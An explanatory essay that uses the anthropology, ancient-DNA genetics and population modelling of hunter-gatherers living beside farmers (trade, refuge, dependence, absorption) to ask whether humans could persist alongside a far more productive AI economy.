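# Can humans persist alongside far more productive AI economies through exchange or refuge?

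## What is an encapsulated people, and why compare one with humans beside AI?

Foragers, or hunter-gatherers, are people who live mainly by hunting wild animals, gathering wild plants and fishing. Until about 12,000 years ago, almost everyone lived this way. Farmers, herders and states have since spread over most of the habitable land, and the remaining foragers have mostly lived next to much larger societies that produced more food. Some forager peoples disappeared soon after the newcomers arrived, while others have lived beside them for centuries. Their history bears on whether humans could persist alongside an economy that is mostly run by artificial intelligence (AI) and outproduces them at nearly everything.

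The Okiek, a hunting people in Kenya, lived alongside the cattle-keeping Maasai. Okiek hunting could not supply food as steadily as a Maasai herd, but the Okiek had the forest and the skill to use it. According to the anthropologists Lee and Daly in *The Cambridge Encyclopedia of Hunters and Gatherers*, they supplied honey and other forest products to the Maasai and to another neighbouring people, the Kipsigis. Foragers in South and Southeast Asia have similarly traded furs, rattan and medicinal plants for rice and metal, some of them for millennia. Humans beside a far more productive AI economy would also need something to sell, or somewhere to live without selling anything.

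### What encapsulation means

Anthropologists call a people encapsulated when a larger and more powerful society surrounds it and has partly absorbed it, though the smaller people remains recognisable. By 1970, political anthropologists were using the word for small political systems that had to adjust to a larger one around them. James Woodburn, who worked with the Hadza of Tanzania, used it in the title of a 1988 essay in which he asked whether the social organization of African hunter-gatherers is best understood as a product of encapsulation. Richard Lee, in *Power and Property in Twenty-First Century Foragers*, follows Woodburn in describing foragers who still occupy their ancestral land, but as encapsulated minorities within a larger system.

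Lee uses encapsulation mainly for a political process, in which a people that used to run its own affairs comes under the influence of its neighbours and ends up inside a state. He calls the economic side commercialization, in which people who used to produce for themselves begin to produce for sale. Wolde Gossa Tadesse's *Introduction* to the volume containing Lee's chapter uses encapsulation more loosely, for the incorporation of a group into any larger and more powerful body, including international institutions. The looser sense suits the comparison with AI better, because an AI economy might come to dominate humans without being a state.

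Lee warns that autonomy does not require isolation and that exchange is not necessarily domination. Every society trades with its neighbours, so if any trade counted as a loss of autonomy, no society would be autonomous. (Scholars dispute how much contact foragers had with farmers in earlier times. Headland and Reid (1989), in *Hunter-Gatherers and Their Neighbors from Prehistory to the Present*, reject the picture of isolated foragers.) Lee also doubts that humble manners prove much. He describes an experienced trader among the Ju/'hoansi, a forager people of the Kalahari desert, who was asked whether he addressed his farming partners as equals or as masters. The trader answered that he would call his partner anything the partner liked, as long as he got good value for his furs.

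Lee proposes testing a society for economic autonomy rather than isolation. A society is economically autonomous if it could feed its members and raise the next generation without outside trade. Solway and Lee (1990), in *Foragers, Genuine or Spurious?*, applied this test to the Ju/'hoansi of the Dobe area in Botswana, many of whom worked for Herero cattle-keepers in the 1960s. The drought of 1964 came close to a natural experiment because the Herero's crops failed and their cows went dry, cutting off the grain and milk that the Ju/'hoansi usually got from them. The Ju/'hoansi carried on without visible hardship, and Herero women joined them in gathering wild food.

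One drought is weak evidence for a claim about generations, since it shows only that people could do without their neighbours' food for a season. Solway and Lee also draw the conclusion for only some of the Dobe population. About 70 per cent of that population lived in its own camps at the time, while the rest lived attached to the cattle posts. Still, this is the right kind of test because it shows what happens to the weaker side when the stronger side stops dealing with it.

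Political autonomy, by contrast, depends less on what a people can do for itself than on whether stronger societies are willing to leave it alone, or whether it can make them. Solway and Lee judged that the Dobe people had no political autonomy in the 1960s, even though many of them could feed themselves at the time. Solway and Lee also distinguish autonomy that a people asserts by its own strength from autonomy that a dominant group imposes because it finds the arrangement useful, for instance because it wants the people's furs. In practice, observers often cannot tell the two apart, because the difference would show only when the furs lost their value.

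### Four outcomes

An encapsulated people can end up in several positions. In mutualistic trade, both sides are better off than they would be without the exchange. In dependence, as the term is used here, one side could not live without the exchange while the other easily could. Solway and Lee use the term more broadly, for any society that cannot reproduce itself without another, even if the other needs it just as badly. The narrower definition separates out the lopsided case because the weaker side then has almost nothing to bargain with.

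A refuge is a place where the weaker people survives because the dominant economy cannot use the land, does not want it, or is kept out by a barrier such as a law. Absorption occurs when members of a people marry into the larger society, or take up its language or way of making a living, until no separate group remains. Killing and disease fall outside all four. They ended some forager peoples before any settled relation with the newcomers could form.

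A people can occupy two of these positions within one year. Lee and Daly describe the Toba of the Argentine Chaco, who travel to plantations each year to earn cash and then return home to forage in the marshes of the Pilcomayo river. "At least we have the bush," the Toba say. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull thought the Mbuti of the Ituri forest in central Africa seemed entirely subservient while they stayed in their neighbours' villages, but quite autonomous once they were back in the forest.

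Over longer periods, peoples move from one position to another. Stiles (2001), in *Hunter-Gatherer Studies*, sorts forager groups into stages by their relations with farming and herding neighbours. The stages are pre-contact, first contact, sporadic exchange, regular accommodation, acculturation, and finally assimilation or annihilation. During accommodation, individual foragers often attach themselves to a patron. By acculturation, the foragers have become a low-status group that often speaks its neighbours' language. Some peoples went from first contact to the last stage within a century, skipping most of the stages in between.

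The order is not fixed, however. In the early twentieth century, the Aweer of Kenya were well into acculturation under the influence of herders, the Warday-Orma. The herders later left the area, and Stiles places the Aweer of his own day one stage back, in accommodation. Lee and Daly report that many South American groups took up mobile hunting and gathering after the European conquests because it made them harder to exploit. Even within a single people, some bands may forage in the bush while others live among the farmers.

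Anthropologists disagree about whether encapsulation can last. Lee regards it as a stage on the way to full integration, during which the outline of the old independence is still visible, and he supposes that nearly every district of a modern state once passed through it. Stiles is more hopeful about groups in the middle stages of his sequence, accommodation and acculturation. Such groups have coexisted with farmers for centuries, and he gives them a future, "albeit precarious". He attributes their coexistence to each side supplying goods the other cannot get at home and using different land. The trade would end if the forest were lost. Lee gives no timetable for integration, so centuries of coexistence do not refute him, but a condition that lasts for centuries may still be worth having even if it eventually ends.

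### Four things that may persist

Saying that a people survived is vague, because it can mean that they are still a distinct group, that they kept their livelihood or their autonomy, or only that they have living descendants. Some of these often survive without the others.

The Punan of the Malinau River in Borneo were once nomadic hunter-gatherers who got rice and cassava from settled neighbours. Katz and Levang report in *At Home in the Forest* that most now live in villages. The Punan still exist as a people, though their nomadic life has largely disappeared. Lee reports that Aboriginal people in western New South Wales have not lived independently by hunting and gathering for at least a century, yet they keep a system of sharing that sets them apart from other Australians. The Wata of Kenya lost their original language during a long acculturation but remained a separate people.

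A group can also keep its livelihood after losing its autonomy. It may still hunt the same ground, but only with the permission of whoever now holds the title. The survival of descendants is the least demanding measure of persistence, since it would be met even if all of them had forgotten where their families came from. Lee and Daly count hundreds of thousands of people in forty countries who are a generation or two removed from foraging, and many of them still see themselves as peoples and make claims on that basis.

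The same distinctions apply to humans beside AI, so an optimist and a pessimist may be talking about different things. Suppose AI did all the work and some authority gave every human a comfortable allowance. The human population would persist, but people would lose their livelihood, in the sense of earning a living by work, and their autonomy would depend on whether anybody could stop the allowance.

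### Some economic terms

A herder who could collect more honey in a day than any Okiek would have what economists call an absolute advantage in honey, meaning more output for the same effort. But collecting honey would take him away from his cattle, and the milk and meat he gave up would be the honey's opportunity cost. The producer who gives up the least of other goods to make a given good has a comparative advantage in it. Someone can therefore have a comparative advantage in honey while being worse than the neighbours at making everything, including honey, and both sides can gain if that person collects the honey and trades it.

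Trade can leave a person better off than before but still below subsistence, the income or resources needed to stay alive. Land is also a fixed factor, an input that investment cannot increase, so two economies that want the same valley have to share it, or one has to leave. A herder may be able to offer more for the valley than a forager who depends on it for food could ever earn from honey.

"Less productive", when it describes foragers, refers only to output per person or per area of land, not to how hard or how well anyone works. Widlok (2020), in *Hunting and gathering*, discusses time-use studies which suggested that hunter-gatherers work fewer hours than farmers. He describes their usual strategy as accepting low production goals and taking care over how food is shared, which leaves time for ritual and company. The ease of this life varies a good deal, and shortages are more common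 in dry country than in rainforest. So the farmers' lead was clearest in how many people a piece of land could feed, and much less clear in output per hour of work.

Living foragers have as long a history as anyone else, and for some of them it includes periods of farming or herding, so they are not relics of the Stone Age. Nor are they lesser people. Widlok points out that the mythology and kinship systems of Aboriginal Australia are among the most complicated in the world. Many foragers also know well how their neighbours live and prefer not to copy them, which is why Lee and Daly insist that foraging can be a positive choice.

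### What the comparison can bear

As of December 2026, there is no economy in which AI outproduces humans at everything. Such an economy would require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace human workers in every task, including physical work. AI systems already carry out long tasks in software, mathematics and scientific research, but people still do most of the building, nursing, cooking and repair work.

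Foragers are worth studying under that supposition because they provide the longest record of people living beside a more productive economy. Theory can show that a weaker producer has something to gain from exchange, but we need actual cases to learn what the stronger side did about the land in the meantime.

The record is biased, though, because the foragers we know about are the ones who survived. Lee and Daly estimate that foragers occupied a third of the globe as recently as 1500. Widlok notes that most hunter-gatherers had already suffered terrible losses and retreated to remote places by the time professional ethnographers arrived in the twentieth century. Studies of living foragers can therefore show what kept certain peoples going, but not how often it worked. They probably also make refuge seem more effective than it was, because ethnographers found the remaining foragers in remote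 places.

Farmers, unlike AI, are human. They ate the same kinds of food as foragers, drank from the same waterholes and sometimes married them. This made them rivals for land, but also customers for meat and honey, and in some cases relatives. AI needs electricity, chips and sites for its machines rather than food, and it isn't obvious in advance whether that would leave humans more or less room than farmers left foragers.

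AI can also be copied. A herder who needed more workers had to either wait years for his children to grow up or hire foragers, and many foragers made part of their living from this work. The owner of an AI system that can do a job needs only enough hardware to run a second copy.

The last difference favours humans, because they build AI and own it at the start. Foragers did not create the farming and herding societies that surrounded them, and they owned no share of the fields and herds.

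## What happened to most foragers when farmers spread?

Most forager peoples did not last beside farmers. Foragers were once nearly all of humanity, but they made up about 1 per cent of the world's population by 1500 and about 0.001 per cent, or one person in 100,000, by 2000. *The Persistence of Hunting and Gathering Economies* (Svizzero and Tisdell, 2015) quotes these figures from the archaeologists Zvelebil and Pluciennik.

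The foragers' share can fall because farmers multiply or because foragers die out, and the two drops probably had different causes. World population was about half a billion in 1500 and six billion in 2000, so the shares come to roughly five million foragers in 1500 and sixty thousand in 2000. Estimates of the human population just before farming are very rough, but are usually a few million. On those numbers, the world may have had about as many foragers in 1500 as it ever did, and most of the first drop came from the growth of farming populations. Between 1500 and 2000, the number of foragers itself fell by something like 99 per cent.

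The total for 1500 also includes many peoples who had not yet lived beside farmers, so their survival until then shows little about coexistence. For example, foragers still held nearly all of Australia, where they had no farming neighbours.

These figures count people by livelihood, so if a forager's daughter grows up to plant wheat, she and her children are not counted, even though the family survives. Learning what happened to the people themselves requires other evidence. Europe has the most, because geneticists have read the DNA of many people who lived there before, during and after farming arrived.

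### What ancient DNA shows about Europe

Farmers from western Anatolia (in present-day Turkey) and the Aegean began to move into Europe about 8,600 years ago. Archaeologists disagreed for decades about whether farming spread because farmers moved or because foragers copied them, but ancient DNA shows that in most of Europe it spread because farmers moved. *A three-population wave-of-advance model for the European early Neolithic* (Aoki, 2020) cites genomes from early farmers in northern and southern Spain with more than 95 per cent Anatolian ancestry. Their ancestors had come from the other end of the Mediterranean and had taken in very few of the foragers they met.

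Not every region went this way. Fernandes, Strapagiel and colleagues (2018) point out in *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* that Baltic foragers took up farming without much genetic input from farmers. In the wetlands of the Rhine and Meuse, forager ancestry stayed high for a long time. Farming eventually replaced foraging in both Spain and the Baltic, but unlike the Spanish foragers, who left few descendants, the Baltic foragers left descendants who farmed the same land.

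Geneticists estimate an ancestry share by treating a mixed population as a weighted average of its sources. Williams and Huber (2025), in *The genomic footprints of migration*, set out the basic equation. Suppose a fraction α of a population's ancestry comes from source 1 and the rest from source 2. If a genetic variant has frequency p₁ in source 1 and p₂ in source 2, its expected frequency in the mixed population is

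p = αp₁ + (1 − α)p₂.

If a hypothetical genetic variant has a frequency of 80 per cent in Anatolian farmers, 20 per cent in European foragers and 74 per cent in a later village, the Anatolian share of the villagers' ancestry is α = (0.74 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.9, or 90 per cent.

A single variant is weak evidence because its frequency also changes by chance from generation to generation, so geneticists average over a very large number of sites in the genome. Many use a program called qpAdm, which also compares the mixed population and its proposed sources with a set of outside reference populations. If the mixed population resembles a reference population in ways the proposed sources cannot explain, the researcher has to reject the proposed mixture. A mixture that passes is consistent with the data, but a different pair of sources might pass too.

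The resulting number reflects who had surviving children with whom. Foragers could have left little trace because farmers or new diseases killed them, because they had fewer children, because they moved away, or because they lived nearby for centuries but married among themselves. Williams and Huber warn that a migration leaves no signal if the migrants had no children in the new place, or if nobody has sampled their bones. The same is true of foragers who died out at the edge of a farming district.

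The difference in numbers makes ancestry shares even harder to interpret. Farming supports many more people on the same land, fifteen times as many in one of Aoki's examples. If incoming farmers filled a region at that density and every forager there then joined them peacefully, the merged population would have one-sixteenth forager ancestry, or about 6 per cent. That is close to the 0 per cent that would result if the farmers had killed every forager. A low share is still evidence against large-scale conversion to farming at the beginning, because foragers who took up farming early would have multiplied along with everyone else.

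It also makes it unlikely that the two groups mixed freely from the start. But they cannot have stayed wholly apart, because later European farmers had some forager ancestry. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (2025) shows that the newcomers' ancestry would have completely replaced the foragers' if no forager had learned to farm or married a farmer.

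Studies of population size also leave the causes unclear. Cortell-Nicolau, Rivas and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers*, fitted a model of two competing populations to radiocarbon dates from three regions. On average, foragers took about 341 years to disappear from eastern Iberia, 523 years on the Japanese island of Kyushu and 735 years in Denmark. The model has a term for foragers lost through contact with farmers. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues call it mortality, but it combines violence, disease, the ruin of hunting grounds and even emigration.

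Those durations are less certain than they look, because each region supplied only 58 to 102 dates. The team also considered only cases in which farmers alone survive in the long run, so the results are much weaker evidence about whether foragers could have survived indefinitely than about how long they lasted. In more than half of the Danish runs that fitted the dates, some foragers remained at the end of the study period.

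### How long the two populations stayed apart

Along the route from Anatolia to central Europe, farmers and foragers seem to have mixed mostly well after the farmers arrived. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, studied 67 ancient genomes from 17 sites, 16 from foragers and 51 from farmers. They simulated the farmers' spread across a grid of 100-kilometre squares, under six scenarios for when and where the two groups mixed, and kept the runs whose genetic differences were closest to those in the real genomes. The scenario in which mixing rose in each place for some time after the farmers arrived had the most support, with a probability of 0.77.

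In that scenario, mixing rises from zero when farmers arrive to about 5 per cent of interactions between the groups. The rise takes about 70 generations, or 1,750 years, though the data also fit anything from 2 to 136 generations. The farmers' breeding population was about five times as large as the foragers'. Tsoupas and colleagues suggest that the first farmers settled on the best soils, away from most foragers, and that the two groups had closer contact later. A crisis among the farmers around 7,000 years ago, which left massacre sites and abandoned villages, may have contributed to the increase, because foragers who joined a smaller population made up a larger share of it.

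A little mixing at each stage of the farmers' advance can add up to a large share of forager ancestry. Tsoupas and colleagues cite simulations in which a mixing rate of 5 per cent at each stage left the final population with about half its ancestry from foragers. Compounding roughly explains this result. If local foragers supply 5 per cent of the founders at each new stage, the Anatolian share shrinks to 0.95 of what it was, and after fourteen stages it is 0.95¹⁴, or 49 per cent. The 95 per cent Anatolian ancestry in Spain, at the end of a long journey, therefore points to very little mixing at each stop.

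In Kuyavia, in north-central Poland, some foragers avoided mixing with farmers for a millennium after farmers arrived in about 5400 BCE. Fernandes and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 17 people who lived there between 4300 and 1900 BCE. One of the earliest, a woman who died in about 4300 BCE, had only forager ancestry, so her ancestors had not mixed with farmers in the forty or so generations since farmers arrived. A second woman had about two-thirds forager and one-third farmer ancestry.

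Fernandes and colleagues conclude that enclaves of foragers lived close to the farming villages for over a thousand years without mixing, on land that did not attract farmers. One skeleton cannot show how close they lived, because the woman or her parents may have come from further away. Fernandes and colleagues also leave open whether the later forager ancestry in Kuyavia came from local or distant groups. It seems secure, though, that unmixed foragers survived somewhere within reach of the villages.

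Both women, however, were buried like ordinary farmers. The unmixed woman is evidence that foragers persisted as a distinct population until 4300 BCE. She was apparently living with farmers by the time she died, which is also evidence that foragers stopped being a distinct population by joining farming communities. Forager ancestry in Kuyavia's farming population kept rising until about 3000 BCE.

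### How absorption works

Absorption consists of changes in livelihood, marriage and language. These changes often reinforce one another, but they can also happen separately and in any order.

Svizzero and Tisdell cite calculations by the economist Samuel Bowles suggesting that the first cereal farmers got less food for an hour's work than foragers did. If so, foragers would have needed some other reason to take up farming. Aoki mentions competition for status, perhaps for marriage partners, as a possible motive.

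Nobody has a good measure of how often foragers converted to farming. Aoki discusses one estimate that each farmer converted 2.3 to 4.7 foragers per generation, based on records of Christian missionaries living among larger numbers of foragers. Aoki suspects this is too high, because the records seem to include only successful missions, and doubts that missionaries behaved much like prehistoric farmers.

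Foragers can also take up farming only in part, and can give it up again. When Richard Lee first visited the Ju/'hoansi of Dobe in 1963 and 1964, none of them were planting anything. When he returned between 1967 and 1969, 51 per cent of the men had planted fields. Headland and Reid explain that the only difference was a drought during his first visit. A season of planting did not make the Ju/'hoansi farmers, but the change becomes hard to reverse when children grow up without learning to live from the bush.

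Foragers and farmers intermarried early in some places. Brunn, near Vienna, is one of the oldest farming settlements in central Europe, from around 5500 BCE. Nikitin, Stadler and colleagues (2019), in *Interactions between earliest Linearbandkeramik farmers and central European hunter gatherers*, obtained DNA from three men buried there. Their forager ancestry was about 12 per cent, 57 per cent and less than 1 per cent. The 57 per cent estimate has a margin of 8 points either way and is about what a man with one forager parent and one farmer parent would have. His tooth enamel indicates that he grew up elsewhere, and he ate a farmer's diet. If foragers and farmers were having children together within a few generations of first contact, the absence of early mixing in Tsoupas and colleagues' simulations can only be true on average.

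The man at Brunn was buried on his left side, like the other farmers. According to *Postmarital residence rules and transmission pathways in cultural hitchhiking*, people with very recent forager ancestry in early farmers' cemeteries in central Europe generally received farmers' burial rites and goods. If the children of mixed marriages nearly always counted as farmers, the foragers lost a member and all of that member's descendants with each such marriage. A small people can disappear this way within a few centuries even if it is healthy and nobody attacks it.

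The clearest cases of language change come from the Philippines. Foragers reached the islands at least 47,000 years ago, and farmers who spoke Austronesian languages arrived from Taiwan 4,000 to 5,000 years ago. In 1989, Headland and Reid described about 25 groups, with some 15,000 members, descended from the earlier inhabitants. The literature calls them Negritos, after a Spanish colonial label. All of these groups now speak Austronesian languages, and their original languages are extinct.

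Headland and Reid argue that trade alone could not have made the foragers switch to the farmers' language, because people can barter for generations and still speak their own language at home. The foragers must have lived closely enough with the farmers to become bilingual, and then a generation of children must have grown up with the farmers' language as their own. Three or four generations could have been enough. Headland and Reid think the foragers later moved apart from the farmers again and kept the new language, which then changed separately. Most Negrito languages are now unintelligible to the farmers next door. Some also retain old grammatical markers that most other Philippine languages have lost, so the foragers must have learned them while the farmers still used them.

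From the amount of later change, Headland and Reid estimated that the switch happened well over 1,000 years ago, and quite possibly 3,000. A more recent study that Reid coauthored complicates this estimate. In *Bayesian phylogenetic analysis of Philippine languages supports a rapid migration* (2024), King, Greenhill and colleagues built family trees from the basic vocabulary of 202 language varieties in the Philippines and Taiwan. On their best tree, forager groups switched to Austronesian languages on ten separate occasions, the first roughly 2,000 years ago and at least one less than 440 years ago. They found no evidence that every group had switched early.

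They also looked for words left over from the lost languages. If a group had kept many of its old words, its branch of the language tree would show a burst of unfamiliar vocabulary at the time of the switch, but they found no such burst. A few old words may survive outside the basic vocabulary, but most of the others seem to be lost. The dates of the switches are less certain than their number might suggest, because neighbouring Philippine languages have borrowed heavily from one another, and borrowing can make two languages look as if they separated more recently than they did.

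The groups that lost their original languages are still separate peoples, and many of them went on hunting and gathering. The Agta of Luzon, for example, get most of their rice from farmers in exchange for meat, forest products and labour.

### When foragers persist

Foragers compete with farmers for land and steadily lose members to the villages at the same time. Aoki's model combines both processes. It has three populations: farmers descended from the migrants, foragers, and converts, who are farmers of forager descent. All three spread across the land and multiply until they run short of room. Farmers and foragers compete for that room, and contact with either kind of farmer turns some foragers into converts.

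For one place, leaving out movement, the equation for the foragers is

yearly change in H = sH(1 − H − bN) − cNH.

H is the density of foragers, as a fraction of what the land would support if they had it to themselves. N is the density of all farmers, as a fraction of what the land would support in farmers. The foragers' own growth rate when they have plenty of room is s, the strength of the farmers' competition is b, and c is the rate at which foragers convert once farmers are at full density. (Aoki uses other letters, writing q for b and g for c/s.)

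Aoki asked when migrant farmers would lead the advance while foragers lived on behind it, as the DNA suggests they did in much of Europe. This outcome requires b + c/s to be below 1, and it requires foragers to compete only weakly with the migrants and more strongly with the converts. Aoki leaves open whether foragers did so, but suggests that people halfway to farming may have encroached on the wild foods that the remaining foragers needed. Aoki could not prove that these necessary conditions are sufficient, though computer simulations behaved as expected.

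In one simulated example, Aoki sets b at 0.1 and c/s at 0.15. Under the formulas, foragers remain at about 81 per cent of their old density after the farmers arrive. But if farmers can live fifteen times as densely as foragers, the foragers would make up only about 7 per cent of the people in the area.

The condition is easiest to see in a simplified case that holds farmers at full density, so that N = 1. (In the full model foragers keep the farmers a little below that, which leaves them somewhat more room.) The foragers' growth rate per head is then

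s(1 − H − b) − c.

Forager density stops changing when this is zero, which happens at H = 1 − b − c/s. Foragers persist only if that density is above zero, which requires b + c/s to be below 1.

Suppose b is 0.6, so farmers take up 60 per cent of the foragers' room. If c/s is 0.2, then H = 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.2, and the foragers settle at a fifth of their former density. If c/s is 0.5, b and c/s add up to 1.1, and no balance is possible. Even when only a few foragers remain and hardly compete with one another, they grow at a rate of 0.4s but lose 0.5s to the villages, so they shrink at a rate of 0.1s until none are left.

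This can take centuries. Cortell-Nicolau and colleagues estimated forager growth rates of under 1 per cent a year in all three regions they studied. With s at 1 per cent, the last foragers in the example would decline by 0.1 per cent a year, and their number would take about 700 years to halve. An anthropologist who studied them for a whole career would probably describe their population as stable. Centuries of coexistence are therefore weak evidence that a people will persist indefinitely.

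A refuge lowers b, because farmers there take less of what foragers live on. Useful trade can lower it too, for instance if the farmers' grain makes up for lost game. Absorption is c, and its effect depends on s. A people with many surviving children can lose many of them to the villages and carry on, but a people weakened by disease may not be able to lose even a few. Trade can also raise c while it lowers b, because people who visit a village regularly learn its language and meet spouses there.

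The 20 per cent competition that Tsoupas and colleagues estimated for central Europe looks mild beside the invented 0.6, but the two numbers are on different scales. Tsoupas and colleagues read theirs to mean that the groups had about a fifth of their resources in common. In the standard form of the competition model they used, such a coefficient counts per head. If each farmer takes a fifth of what a forager needs, and five farmers live where one forager could, then together they take everything, and b is about 1. Many farmers who each do little harm can displace foragers as thoroughly as a few who do a lot. (For the southern part of the route, Tsoupas and colleagues did not estimate competition but simply set it at its maximum.)

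A people that fails the condition because b is too high can vanish without descendants, but if c is too high, it leaves descendants among the farmers. The model treats both as constant, though in practice farmers clear more forest as they multiply, and marriages become more common as the groups get used to each other. It also leaves out the possibility of a single massacre or epidemic, which could end a people whose numbers were otherwise in balance.

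### What the survivors can teach

Anthropologists could visit only the peoples who were still there, so their studies are prone to survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from only the cases that lasted.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 forager peoples traded with farmers, 100 kept away from them, and 5 from each group survived. Trade made no difference to survival in this example. But a researcher who visited only the survivors could describe in detail how trade feeds five of them, and might conclude that it saved them. To discover the mistake, the researcher would have to count the 95 trading peoples who are gone.

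Some of the foragers who disappeared had long dealt with farmers. Farming stopped spreading just south of Denmark for more than a thousand years, and archaeologists have found extensive signs of contact across the frontier, especially after about 4400 BCE. When farmers moved north in about 4000 BCE, the Danish foragers still disappeared within several centuries.

The same bias affects the Philippine evidence. The ten language switches that King and colleagues identified all belong to groups that remained distinct. If other forager groups changed their language and then married into the farming population, their descendants now count as farmers, and nobody would look for a switch in their history. So these cases show that a people can remain distinct after losing its language, but not how often that happens.

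Some recent forager peoples descend from farmers. The Mlabri, about 300 people in northern Thailand and Laos, hunt, gather and trade with settled neighbours. Svizzero and Tisdell cite genetic evidence that a few people from a farming population founded the group between 500 and 1,000 years ago, although researchers dispute how typical the case is. Polynesian settlers on the Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, gave up farming because their tropical crops would not grow there and the sea was rich in food. A list of recent forager peoples therefore overstates how many have always foraged.

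Surviving foragers are still good evidence on some points. One people that has lived beside farmers for many centuries refutes the claim that foragers can never do so. Survivors can also explain what they sell, whom they marry and why they stay in the forest, which bones and radiocarbon dates seldom reveal. But a researcher cannot estimate the odds of survival from survivors alone, and would need to know how all the peoples in a region were living before it was clear which of them would last.

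Failing that, the best cases are changes that someone recorded as they happened. What happens to a people after it loses its buyers or its forest shows more clearly what had sustained it than if it had always had both.

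## When does trade with farmers sustain foragers, and when does it make them dependent?

In 1989 Headland and Reid proposed that most foragers of the last few thousand years had traded with farmers, herders or states, and had often grown a little food as well. They were arguing against what they called the isolate model, the belief held by many anthropologists for much of the twentieth century that most foragers had kept to themselves until recently. In their view, the hunters whom anthropologists met in the forest were there partly because farmers and distant merchants wanted forest products.

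Their main case was the Agta, who live in the mountain forests of eastern Luzon in the Philippines. Dean Worcester, an American colonial official, visited a remote stretch of that coast in 1909 and wrote that the Agta there had had almost no contact with outsiders. Yet he also recorded clay pots, metal fishhooks, metal arrowheads and commercial cloth in their shelters. Spanish reports from the 1740s describe Agta trading forest products for rice, tobacco and metal tools. Archaeologists have found that people were growing rice on the edge of Agta country by 1400 BCE. Living near farmers does not prove that the Agta traded with them, but the Agta's change of language shows that their ancestors once lived closely with farmers.

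None of the nine comments printed with the article defended the isolate model, but several commentators thought Headland and Reid had overreached. Peter Gardner named several peoples they had not considered, from the Andaman Islands to the tip of South America, and pointed out that other scholars had attacked the idea of isolation decades earlier. Karl Hutterer agreed with the thesis but stressed how much contact had varied. Tasmania was cut off by the end of the last ice age, whereas foragers in Southeast Asia had probably dealt with farmers for thousands of years. In their reply, Headland and Reid conceded that they should have written "most" foraging societies instead of implying all, and that their model was a theory that needed testing.

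Arkadiusz Marciniak objected that it was too general to say that both sides had profited from contact. Headland and Reid call the relation symbiosis, a word biologists use for parasitism as well as for mutual benefit, and their footnote lists both. Three thousand years of symbiosis would show that farmers and foragers had long dealt with each other, but not whether the foragers gained.

The sharpest dispute over whether foragers had been isolated concerned the Kalahari. Carmel Schrire and Edwin Wilmsen argued that centuries of contact with herders had fundamentally changed Ju/'hoansi society, and the archaeologist James Denbow dated exchange networks in the Dobe area to more than 1,200 years ago. Richard Lee accepted that the Ju/'hoansi had long known farming and herding, but denied that contact had transformed them. Headland and Reid point out that in 1963 people in eight of the nine Dobe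 camps lived alongside herders and worked for them part of the time, while Solway and Lee counted most of the population as living in camps of their own. The drought of 1964 is more useful than either count for judging dependence, because the Ju/'hoansi managed without the herders' food.

### What the Agta sold and ate

Agta men hunted wild pig, deer and monkey with bows and arrows, but their families' staple food was rice, which they got from lowland farmers in exchange for meat, other forest products and labour. According to Headland and Reid, only 2 per cent of meals included wild starchy foods among the Agta of Casiguran, the group Headland knew best. These Agta grew less than 5 per cent of their rice. In a typical year, about a quarter of households planted anything, on plots that averaged a sixth of a hectare.

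At first sight, the Agta's trade with farmers looks like comparative advantage, because the Agta knew the forest and the farmers had the paddies. The figures also suggest dependence. The Agta grew almost no rice and ate almost no wild starch, so it seems they would have been in trouble if the farmers had stopped selling them rice.

The figures don't show which description is right, because they record what people ate when rice was available, not whether they could have fed themselves without it. Headland also published the starch figure in 1987, after loggers had cut much of the forest, and earlier generations may have dug more wild roots.

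Marciniak asked why the Agta, who knew how to grow rice, had not simply become farmers. Headland and Reid answered that there were several reasons, but the main one was that the dominant peoples of the area had prevented them from farming, usually by depriving them of land. The Agta's advantage in hunting therefore came partly from skill and partly from having no secure field to plant, which complicates the textbook picture of trade somewhat. Both sides can still gain from an exchange under those conditions, even though one has already limited the other's alternatives.

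### Could anyone live in the rainforest without farmers?

Whether the Agta could have managed without rice depends on what the forest can supply. Headland named this the wild yam question. In a tropical rainforest, the foods that give people energy are scattered and seasonal. Game supplies plenty of protein but is often lean, and people cannot live on lean meat alone for long, so foragers also need fat or starch. Wild yams are the most promising source of starch. If there are too few of them, nobody could have lived in the forest all year without crops from outside.

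Headland and Reid believe that trade with farmers made the Philippine rainforest habitable for the Agta. They suggest that the ancestors of the Agta lived in more open, wooded savanna and moved into the rainforest only once they could get cultivated starch for at least part of the year. On this view, the Agta went there to collect things to sell, not because farmers pushed them out.

Headland and Reid made a stronger claim about central Africa, where the literature uses the name Pygmies for several forager peoples, among them the Efe and Mbuti of the Ituri forest and the Aka and Baka further west. Restating their argument in 1991, they wrote that any Pygmies who tried to live there independently would probably have starved within the year. They relied on studies of the forest's wild foods and on the fact that no anthropologist or archaeologist had found a Pygmy group living apart from farmers.

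The absence of independent groups is weak evidence that foragers can't live on wild food alone, because people who could live on wild yams might still prefer to swap some meat for bananas or cassava. Colin Turnbull, who lived with the Mbuti, maintained that they could live on wild food and sometimes did.

Researchers in southern Cameroon directly tested whether foragers can live without farmed food. In August 2003, six married Baka couples spent 20 days with them in the forest, eating no farmed or bought food except salt and pepper. Eight couples did the same in October 2005. Nobody on either trip lost weight from lack of food. After another trip of 14 days in April 2010, the researchers concluded that this forest probably has enough wild yams and similar plants to sustain a life of foraging.

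The trips covered a short dry season and two rainy seasons, but not the main dry season. They also involved only a few couples, and a forest that feeds sixteen people for three weeks might not feed all the Baka for a year. The yams are not entirely wild either, because Baka tend the plants where they grow. An experiment begun in 1994 indicated that this tending increases the yield of tubers without killing the plants. Even so, it now seems unlikely that foragers in that part of Cameroon would starve within a year. The result does not necessarily apply to Luzon, where the forest is different and may contain less starch.

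If wild food is enough to live on, something other than hunger must explain why Baka now grow crops and work for farmers. The anthropologist Yasuoka, who spent 25 months in a Baka village between 2001 and 2008, therefore asks what could make hunter-gatherers choose the farmers' way of life.

### What kept the trade going

In central Africa, foragers often traded forest goods for crops through lasting personal ties with farmers. In these ties a patron, the more powerful partner, supplied goods and favours, and a client repaid him in goods, work and loyalty. Stiles describes individual foragers trying to formalise such a tie by treating a farmer as a father or older brother, with the forager always in the junior role. In his comment on Headland and Reid, Stefan Seitz adds that Pygmies and their Bantu-speaking neighbours still share clans. Since people inherit their clan, a forager's children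 have a connection to the farmer's family before they have traded anything.

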